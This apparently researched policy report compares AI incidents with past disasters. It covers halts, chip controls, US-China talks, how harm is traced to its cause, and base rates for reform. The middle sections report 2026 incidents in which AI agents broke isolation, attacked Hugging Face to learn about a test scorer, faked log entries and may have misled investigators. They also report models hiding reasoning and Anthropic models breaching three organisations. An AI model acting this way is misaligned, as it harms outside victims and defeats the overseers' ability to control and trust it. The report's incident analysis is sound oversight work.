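|---|---|---|
| Average lag in May 2026 | 4 months | 2 months past it |
| 8-point gap at the Kimi models' recent pace | About 6.5 months | Just short of it |
| Lag in cyber skills in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | About level or slightly short |
| Average lag, if private tests would nearly double it | Nearly 8 months | Almost 2 months short |

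A six-month halt would therefore use up most or all of the American lead. A three-month halt probably wouldn't, but one as long as the NRC's 11-month pause would exceed every estimate of that lead in the table.

The followers would have reached the frozen level even without the halt. The halt would only stop American developers from moving further ahead in the meantime. Someone who thinks the lead is needed for defence will consider this a serious drawback, but it may seem worth accepting to someone who is mainly worried about what the next American model might do.

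### Chips and data centres

Supporters of a halt can reply that AI depends on hardware as well as software. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in enormous data centres. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that this makes computing power a good point of control. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and governments can keep buyers from getting them. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Hatz cites this work among proposals that treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb.

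The best answer to the worked example is that officials could verify a domestic halt by monitoring a fairly small number of buildings. They could also slow foreign competitors by denying them chips, so the country would lose less of its lead during a halt of a given length.

The US government can restrict chip sales, but its policy in 2026 was inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. Two of the buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

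Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule on this until 16 November 2026. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping advanced chips reach China, and to six other companies in Southeast Asia. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues recount that members of both parties in Congress were then trying to add tighter chip rules to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

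Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States will be able to limit China's access to advanced chips for some time. But Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and by early 2026 open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier. The lag might have been longer with better enforcement, or shorter without the restrictions.

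Chip controls also work slowly. A ban issued on the first day of a six-month halt wouldn't remove the chips that foreign developers already had. It would do even less about models already downloaded, since using a model takes much less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Chip controls could therefore support a planned halt, with the restrictions already in place, much better than one improvised after a disaster.

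### Chernobyl

Unlike the three American disasters, the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 required a lot of help from other governments. The wind carried radioactive material across Europe, and on 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected it before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to tell other countries quickly about a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Convention on Assistance sets out how countries can ask for and provide help. The first came into force on 27 October 1986 and the second in February 1987.

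The governments could agree so quickly because they already had a forum. The Soviet Union and the Western countries belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who knew how to draft treaties. The negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The fallout was a shared problem, and everyone knew its source.

The conventions gave nobody the power to inspect a reactor or shut one down, and they left notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. The Soviet Union restarted the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl, and the countries that had received the fallout couldn't order them closed. The last one ran until December 2000.

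Chernobyl is a better precedent than Three Mile Island for an AI incident whose harm crosses borders. It suggests that governments might agree within months to warn one another about serious incidents, but not that they would agree to halt the technology. AI has no body like the IAEA that includes both the United States and China and has years of technical work behind it, so even an agreement on warnings could take longer than it did in 1986.

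### Military value and talks with China

Deepwater Horizon didn't make anyone want to cause a blowout. But if an AI system shut down a country's power grid, military planners everywhere would learn that such an attack was possible, and they might demand both better defences and the ability to carry out similar attacks. The Soviet Union had a small atomic bomb programme before August 1945. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria to run a far larger one.

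Something like this argument already appears in American policy. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On that view, a serious attack with a Chinese model would be a reason for American developers to go faster. An attack with an American model might be one too, if officials concluded that China would soon have a model just as good.

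The effect should be weaker after an accident. A model that misdiagnoses thousands of patients has no military appeal, and generals don't want a system that ignores its orders. Rivals may therefore share an interest in preventing loss of control even while they compete on other things.

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), and held their first AI dialogue under Donald Trump in September. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he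 wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

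The summit came three days after the new American rule on overseas data centres. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Nuclear history gives some idea of how far such talks might go. Hatz describes work by Ding (2024) on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing something sensitive. Sharing tests of frontier models may raise the same problem, since a good test for dangerous cyber skills also shows what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. A warning channel requires less trust and is probably the most useful thing the two governments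 have agreed on so far. Either government could use it to tell the other that a model had escaped or an attack was under way. Nothing they have announced would oblige China to halt its developers if the United States halted its own.

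## Forensic evidence on how quickly harm is traced to its cause

Attributing harm involves three questions: which system is causing it, why it happened, and who is legally responsible. A government can switch off a dangerous system once it has answered the first, but it can't be confident of having fixed the system until it has answered the second, and it can't make anyone pay until the law settles the third. People who call AI harm hard to trace rarely specify which question they mean, although the answers are often found years apart.

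### The three disasters

The table shows how long each answer took, counting from the day of the disaster.

| Disaster | Which source | Why it happened | Who is responsible in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Same morning | 216 days (Kemeny Commission) | 17 years (a federal judge dismisses about 2,000 injury claims) |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 3 days (the FBI publishes the hijackers' names) | 1,045 days (9/11 Commission) | Still open in 2025, when the accused planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, had not stood trial |
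| Deepwater Horizon | At once | 266 days (presidential commission) | Over 4 years (a federal judge assigns 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 to Transocean and 3 to Halliburton) |

The immediate source of the harm was easy to identify in all three cases. Flight attendants on the first hijacked airliner phoned in some of the hijackers' seat numbers before it hit the World Trade Center. Working out how the harm happened took longer, and investigators kept revising their explanations. Engineers didn't see how badly the core at Three Mile Island was damaged until they lowered a camera into the reactor in 1982. In 2014, federal investigators were still changing the account of why the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had failed.

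Governments mostly acted once they knew the source of the harm, without waiting for a full explanation. Salazar ordered the break-up of the MMS before anyone knew exactly why the well had blown out, and Bush signed the law creating the TSA more than two and a half years before the 9/11 Commission reported. A slow explanation of an AI incident therefore needn't delay the official response, but failure to identify its source might.

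### Anthrax, a market crash and COVID-19

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials initially thought the first patient diagnosed might have caught the disease naturally. Scientists soon recognised the strain as one that American laboratories used in research, but many laboratories had it. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him $5.8 million.

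New genetic tests led the FBI to a flask at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept it, had been helping the investigators analyse anthrax since 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. The FBI named him on 6 August, nearly seven years after the first letters. In 2011 a panel of the National Academies concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from.

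On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. This stock-market crash took a long time to explain because the evidence consisted of an enormous number of orders on many exchanges, which kept separate records, not because anyone had hidden it. American regulators took 147 days to publish their full explanation, which emphasised one fund's very large automated sale. Almost five years after the crash, British police arrested a trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

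Scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks of the first reported cases in Wuhan in December 2019, but they still disagree about how people first caught it. The Chinese authorities closed and cleaned the market linked to many early cases before anyone had tested the live wild animals sold there. They also control the records of the city's virus laboratories. A World Health Organization expert group wrote in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China hadn't shared the data the group had asked for.

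Governments sometimes acted before they knew the cause. Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens in June 2002, six years before the FBI named Ivins. American regulators approved automatic trading halts for individual shares 35 days after the 2010 crash, before they knew what had caused it. Both measures would have made sense under almost any explanation. Blaming a particular laboratory or country early is much harder, and the FBI's mistaken suspicion of Hatfill shows the risk of trying.

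All these obstacles can occur with AI. A criminal may hide, the evidence may be scattered among several companies, and whoever holds most of it may not want to share it.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In most of the known incidents of 2026, developers were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and the models got into real ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers that models had tried to cheat on such tests. The table gives the dates for four incidents.

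| Incident | Date of the act | Source identified | Who identified it | Victim or government told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take control of a software store inside OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI | The store's maker, JFrog, learns of the security flaw on 6 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, by comparing records with Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself; OpenAI tells it the source on 20 July |
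| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Probably the developer | The Australian government, 10 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic | Public disclosure on 30 July |

An agent here is a copy of a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a computer terminal, and left to work on a task. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

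The speeds vary widely. OpenAI found the source of the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, whereas the Australian government didn't learn about the Medicare incident for 84 days. Anthropic's disclosure covered events up to three months old. It came nine days after OpenAI's, so Anthropic may have searched its records once it knew what to look for. If so, developers can find incidents in their records that neither they nor the victims noticed at the time, but only if they search for them.

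The table also contains only incidents that somebody traced to a developer, so it can't show how often such tracing fails.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had hired outside forensic specialists and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't name the system's developer. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

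According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff didn't at first connect the activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

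It took both companies' records to settle the matter. Hugging Face had a strong clue pointing to OpenAI and might eventually have followed it to the right answer, but OpenAI could confirm that answer internally within hours.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May its agents started leaving one another messages in the internal software store, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. One team noticed around then. On 27 June an alert led staff to a security test in which agents were using the store to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the store to break down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*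 (2026) counts these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI identified the system behind the June activity within a day, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. The NRC had made a similar mistake with the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, when it had the facts in its files but nobody drew the right conclusion in time.

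### An investigation on the suspect's premises

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, and Redwood Research studies ways of keeping untrustworthy models under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best outside evidence on any AI incident so far.

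They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer.

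The scorer didn't check for that. OpenAI hadn't set it up to read the agents' records, so the agents could have got full marks by just submitting the answers. The investigators could discover this mistake because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI kept it. The FBI had no such record for the anthrax letters. Even for 9/11, where the attackers' identities were soon clear, investigators had to reconstruct the plan from travel records, bank transfers and later interrogations.

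The Hugging Face agents' notes are fairly good evidence of why they acted, because the notes matched what the agents went on to do, over several days and in hundreds of separate records. Still, written reasoning isn't a perfect record of why a model acts. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and found that models often used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

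The investigation had serious limits, most of which the investigators disclosed. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and supplied the data. Redwood Research (2026) explains in its version of the report that the agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI was investigating it. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that any removal important to their conclusions was disclosed in the text.

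The three had too much material to read themselves: about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They noticed that it made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The FBI relied on Ivins in a similar way, but didn't know at the time that he was a suspect.

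The records weren't entirely reliable, because some agents had tried to alter or delete evidence of what they had done. The investigators found small faked entries in about 7 percent of the records. They found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. They knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and acknowledged that this affected some of their wording and redactions. Each visit gave them broader data than the last and led them to revise their findings. A government inspector with the power to demand records wouldn't have depended on OpenAI's goodwill for the second and third visits.

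### Rogue agents or careless engineers

OpenAI and the outside investigators have a small disagreement about part of the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tests, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly looking for information about the scorer. The larger public dispute is about whether the agents' conduct was the cause at all.

In *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, from the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". She argues that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, and that describing the models as rogue, with independence or intent of their own, makes them look powerful and excuses the people who ran them. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face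 Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI gave every supposedly isolated agent access to a shared service that was itself connected to a wider network. Security engineers have known for decades that they should expect such an enclosure to fail and put further barriers behind it.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* took the same side in an analysis that *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) dates to 11 September. According to a summary by Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, the analysis concluded that the failure was human, because OpenAI's engineers had disabled safeguards, recognised that a model was exploiting a weakness and let the test continue.

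OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company had turned off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Its staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, and testing resumed on 7 July. But the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert, and the agents used a different flaw, though Townhall's summary makes the two episodes look like one. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone at OpenAI watched the break-in and allowed it to continue.

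Others give the model more of the blame. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system going rogue, because the agents entered another company's network without any human knowing or approving. It adds that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers, so the company could still shut them down. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* dismisses the theory that the incident was a marketing stunt, pointing out that OpenAI did not notice for days that it had lost control.

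The agents' instructions were to use one particular weakness in a test program, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. At least one refused to join in because it considered the activity malicious. Marcus was therefore wrong to say, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, soon after OpenAI's first announcement, that the agents were only following instructions, though he was right that they were pursuing the goal they had been set and hadn't invented a grander one. Higgins goes further and writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI meant to keep them apart in this test, although it had trained its models to work together through an official tool.

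Both explanations are needed, because better barriers would probably have kept the agents inside OpenAI's network, and the weak barriers wouldn't have mattered if the agents had respected the limits of their task. OpenAI accepts this in its report and plans changes to its security and to how it trains models.

The Kemeny Commission faced much the same dispute in 1979, over the roles of a faulty valve and the operators' mistakes. It traced the mistakes to poor training and confusing instruments and procedures. It could investigate the utility, the manufacturer and the NRC in the same inquiry. The outside investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to examine the equivalent questions.

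The cause of the harm affects who should take control. People who blame careless engineering will want inspectors to check how developers isolate and monitor their models, which existing security agencies could probably do. If they blame the model's behaviour instead, they have more reason to want control over training, and perhaps a halt until developers can explain what went wrong.

### Responsibility in law

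Within a day of finding out, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a court wouldn't need long to establish who did it. It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that a person who had done the same thing would have committed a felony. But the main American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. OpenAI's employees apparently didn't intend the attack, and a prosecutor can't charge a model.

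A civil claim for negligence would be easier, since the alert of 27 June suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen some of the danger. The company might reply that others had been careless too, because the agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet. A researcher at Georgetown University told CNBC that in some cases the front door had been left open, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. A judge could divide the fault between several companies, as happened with BP, Transocean and Halliburton, but that ruling took more than four years.

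### When the developer has no records

The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that a developer can often quickly identify its own model as the cause, and can learn more about why it acted than police can usually learn about why a burglar did. They are therefore poor support for a general claim that AI harm is hard to trace.

The same can be true when a criminal or a foreign government misuses a model that runs on a developer's servers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September and took about ten days to work out its extent and ban the accounts. It published little evidence that outsiders could use to check who was behind the attack, so the public had to rely on the company's own attribution.

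An open-weight model leaves no such records with its developer, because the attacker runs it on other computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the reasons why misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. Investigators would have to rely on the methods they use for other hacking, such as tracing internet addresses, payments and rented servers. These methods sometimes work fast. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after it came to light. They may also fail completely, and even an investigation that identifies the attacker may never establish which model helped.

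Identifying the model used in an attack could also mislead officials about who was responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If that model were open-weight, anyone could have used it, including an American teenager or a rival government that wanted China to be blamed. Officials under pressure might respond before the attacker was identified.

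Biological attacks would be even harder to trace. Investigators might take months to decide that an outbreak was deliberate, and they nearly failed to recognize this with the first anthrax patient. The spores or virus would carry no sign of which model the attacker had consulted, so someone would have to find the attacker's computer or the developer's record of the conversation.

Harm is therefore hardest to trace when it comes from hidden misuse or is spread thinly over many people. A medical model that makes slightly worse decisions than a doctor might kill hundreds of patients without any single death looking suspicious. Three Mile Island had the same problem on a tiny scale, since nobody could have identified any cancer deaths it caused. But the meltdown was impossible to miss, and a slightly faulty medical model might not produce any such event.

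Governments could depend less on developers by requiring them to keep records for a fixed period, give copies to an outside body and report incidents promptly. But California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it puts no pressure on developers to look for incidents, and a developer that doesn't search its records can honestly report none.

### Why a retrained model is unlike a repaired aircraft

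Air-crash investigators have a good record of finding and fixing the causes of accidents, but the changes made after a Comet crash in 1954 did not prevent another. The Comet was the first jet airliner in commercial service. One broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954. Engineers thought a fire was the most likely cause and modified the aircraft to protect against one. Comets resumed flying on 23 March, and another broke up sixteen days later.

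This time the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure repeatedly to imitate flights until the metal cracked near an opening in the fuselage. The wreckage from Elba showed similar damage. The engineers had reproduced the failure, found the part responsible and learned what to change, and the lesson applied to every aircraft built the same way.

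OpenAI's repairs of early July resemble the first modifications to the Comet. OpenAI closed the route its agents had used and started again, and a day later the agents found another. The barriers it has since announced address the engineering problem better. It has restricted its research network, put risky work in stronger enclosures and added monitoring. Outsiders could test these changes by attacking them, much as engineers tested the Comet's cabin.

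The model's behaviour is harder to repair. A frontier model has an enormous number of parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time, so investigators can't point to the few that made it attack Hugging Face as they could point to a crack. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and probing the surrounding systems had become more common during some runs, and that training had rewarded some of it. It also found that tasks no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

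This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without rewarding those tricks and see whether it still broke out. That could be very expensive for a large model, and the result might vary between training runs. The Comet's engineers could test a whole aircraft in the tank, but neither OpenAI's researchers nor the outside investigators could run the model again in July and August, because OpenAI had locked it away for safety.

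If OpenAI retrains a model until it stops attacking outside systems in tests, the training may have removed the tendency, or only taught the model not to show it in situations that look like the tests. Engineers can't yet reliably distinguish the two by examining the parameters, though more varied tests add some confidence. In OpenAI's experiments, the tendency to compromise systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a model worked with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. That reduction doesn't explain the original behaviour, and the company runs many models without those protections during research.

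METR wants investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outsiders would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asks for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' experts to understand their aircraft, but it controls the flight recorders, can demand documents and decides for itself what to publish.

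Such powers would help with records and independence, but they wouldn't give investigators a reliable way to explain a model's behavior. A new AI regulator might therefore concentrate on the barriers around models, which it could inspect and order a developer to strengthen, and have much less evidence for deciding whether a retrained model was safe to release.

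## Comparison with a wider set of disasters

People remember Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon partly because of the institutions that followed them. On 5 April 2010, fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29. No new agency followed, and hardly anyone mentions the mine in discussions of AI. Forecasters who take their cases from disasters that led to change will overestimate how often disasters lead to change, an error called selection bias.

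### The base rate and the missing cases

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few trials. If something has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every underlying rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Three disasters that all led to institutions give a chance of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or four-fifths, that the next one will too.

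This section adds five American disasters that did not lead to a lasting body. A lasting body here means a new or rebuilt organisation that oversees the activity concerned and still exists five years later.

| Disaster | Harm | Official response | Why it counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010 | 29 deaths | The House rejected a mine-safety bill that December | The existing mine regulator carried on in much the same form |
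| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | About 160 American deaths, including indirect ones | President Obama set up a rebuilding task force | The task force was temporary |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | 26 deaths at the school, 20 of them children | A Senate majority backed wider background checks but fell short of the 60 votes needed | Congress created nothing |
| West, Texas, fertiliser explosion, 2013 | 15 deaths | A working group of agencies reviewed chemical safety; stricter rules came in 2017 and the government repealed most of them in 2019 | No agency gained a lasting new role |
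| Equifax data breach, 2017 | Hackers took personal data on about 147 million people | Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, and Congress made credit freezes free | Existing agencies handled the case |

The record is now three successes in eight trials, and the estimate falls to (3 + 1)/(8 + 2), or two-fifths. This estimate is still very uncertain, since on the same assumptions there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 17 and 66 percent.

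The result also depends heavily on the choice of cases. Hurricane Katrina isn't in the table because it is hard to classify. In 2006 Congress rebuilt the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had handled the storm badly, and someone who counts Carter's reorganisation of the NRC as a success should probably count this too. Adding Katrina as a success gives an estimate of 5/11, or 45 percent, and adding it as a failure gives 36 percent. Leaving Katrina out but adding two other successes would raise the estimate to 50 percent. These are the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which led Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency, and the 2011 Fukushima accident, after which Japan set up a new nuclear regulator. A sceptic could instead count Deepwater Horizon as a failure, because the successors to the MMS mostly inherited its powers. That would leave two successes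 in eight and an estimate of 30 percent.

The first calculation has a deeper problem. If a disaster is listed only because an institution followed, every case on the list will be a success, whether the true rate is 5 percent or 95 percent. The three cases therefore provide no information about the rate, and someone who started from Laplace's assumption should stay at one half. The five extra cases have the opposite problem, since they were chosen because nothing lasting followed. So neither four-fifths nor two-fifths is a measured base rate. To measure one, a researcher would have to set the rule for including disasters, such as a minimum number of deaths or cost of damage, before looking up what governments did.

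### Research that compares many disasters

The study closest to this procedure is about natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) uses reports from 85 countries on their progress in 22 kinds of disaster preparation, each scored from 1 to 5. It compares each country's average score in 2007–2011 with its average in 2011–2015, and tests whether countries improved more if they had suffered more disasters than usual in the first period, or deadlier or costlier ones.

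About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement and a fifth got worse, but the connection between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. This held when the researchers allowed for income, type of hazard and starting score, and when they defined "usual" by the previous 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had suffered similarly unusual disasters, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

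The Japanese result shows a weakness of the study as evidence about institutions. Fukushima happened in those years, and Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) quotes Nohrstedt's own warning that the accident changed Japan's energy policy, which the scores didn't cover. The governments also scored themselves, and a flood has no manufacturer for voters to blame. The study is good evidence that worse disasters don't automatically bring more reform, but it doesn't provide a base rate for AI.

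Birkland's work on several kinds of disaster helps to explain why severity predicts so little. In *After Disaster*, he found that problems got more attention after disasters that caused more damage and received more news coverage, but that the politics of each field also made a large difference to what happened next. Earthquakes and hurricanes are a good example. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and California in 1971. Seismologists and engineers had been asking for one. Hurricanes did great damage every few years, but no comparable group of experts was pushing for a hurricane programme, and Congress didn't create one for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake programme.

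Even where a programme existed, politicians preferred to pay for repairs. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* reports that from 1988 to mid-1996, spending from the main federal fund for reducing future damage was less than 2 percent of the government's spending on general disaster relief. Voters notice relief payments more than they notice damage that was prevented. After an AI incident, politicians may likewise find it more appealing to compensate the victims and fix the particular fault than to reduce future risks.

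Counting an institution as a success also ignores whether it was the right one. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that little about the 9/11 attacks pointed to a failure of emergency management, since the rescue work in New York and at the Pentagon went reasonably well. Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security anyway. The CIA and the FBI, which had much more to do with preventing attacks, had enough political power to stay out. FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of the department and got it back only after Katrina. This suggests that after an AI incident, a politically weak body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more likely than the NSA to be moved into another department, regardless of which was at fault.

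The most detailed comparison of industrial crises is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book with ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. It can't supply a base rate either. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some change in regulation usually followed, because they wanted to know how it happened. They mention American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps led to no significant change. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, said in a talk that crises "sometimes" spur new regulation.

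The project is more useful on what separates real reform from cosmetic reform. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), presented at the same conference, lists several factors that favor real reform. Officials had already invested in a reform that others had blocked, the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains, or people feel that the same thing could happen to them, either because it happened nearby or because they rely on similar technology. A persuasive story about the cause also helps, as does a run of similar crises, which can build pressure and give officials time to improve their proposals. That last factor is hard to reconcile with Birkland's suspicion that frequent events stop attracting attention, though both may be right at different times.

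Balleisen also warned that reform often takes a decade or more, and he asked whether the response to Deepwater Horizon had been limited or cosmetic. A body that takes ten years to set up would be of little use for a technology that changes every few months.

### Disasters and international agreements

Congress can create a national body without asking anyone abroad, but rules for a global technology probably require other governments to agree. In the best-known cases, five conditions seem to have helped a disaster or a scientific warning lead to an international agreement:

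- An organisation with the right experts already exists, and the rival governments belong to it.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The most powerful governments and companies have something to gain from agreeing.
- Someone has a workable remedy ready.

Three Mile Island met few of these. Foreign governments sent observers and changed how they trained operators, but the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and nobody negotiated a treaty. Chernobyl met all five and led to two conventions within months. Fukushima also received the maximum severity rating, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan.

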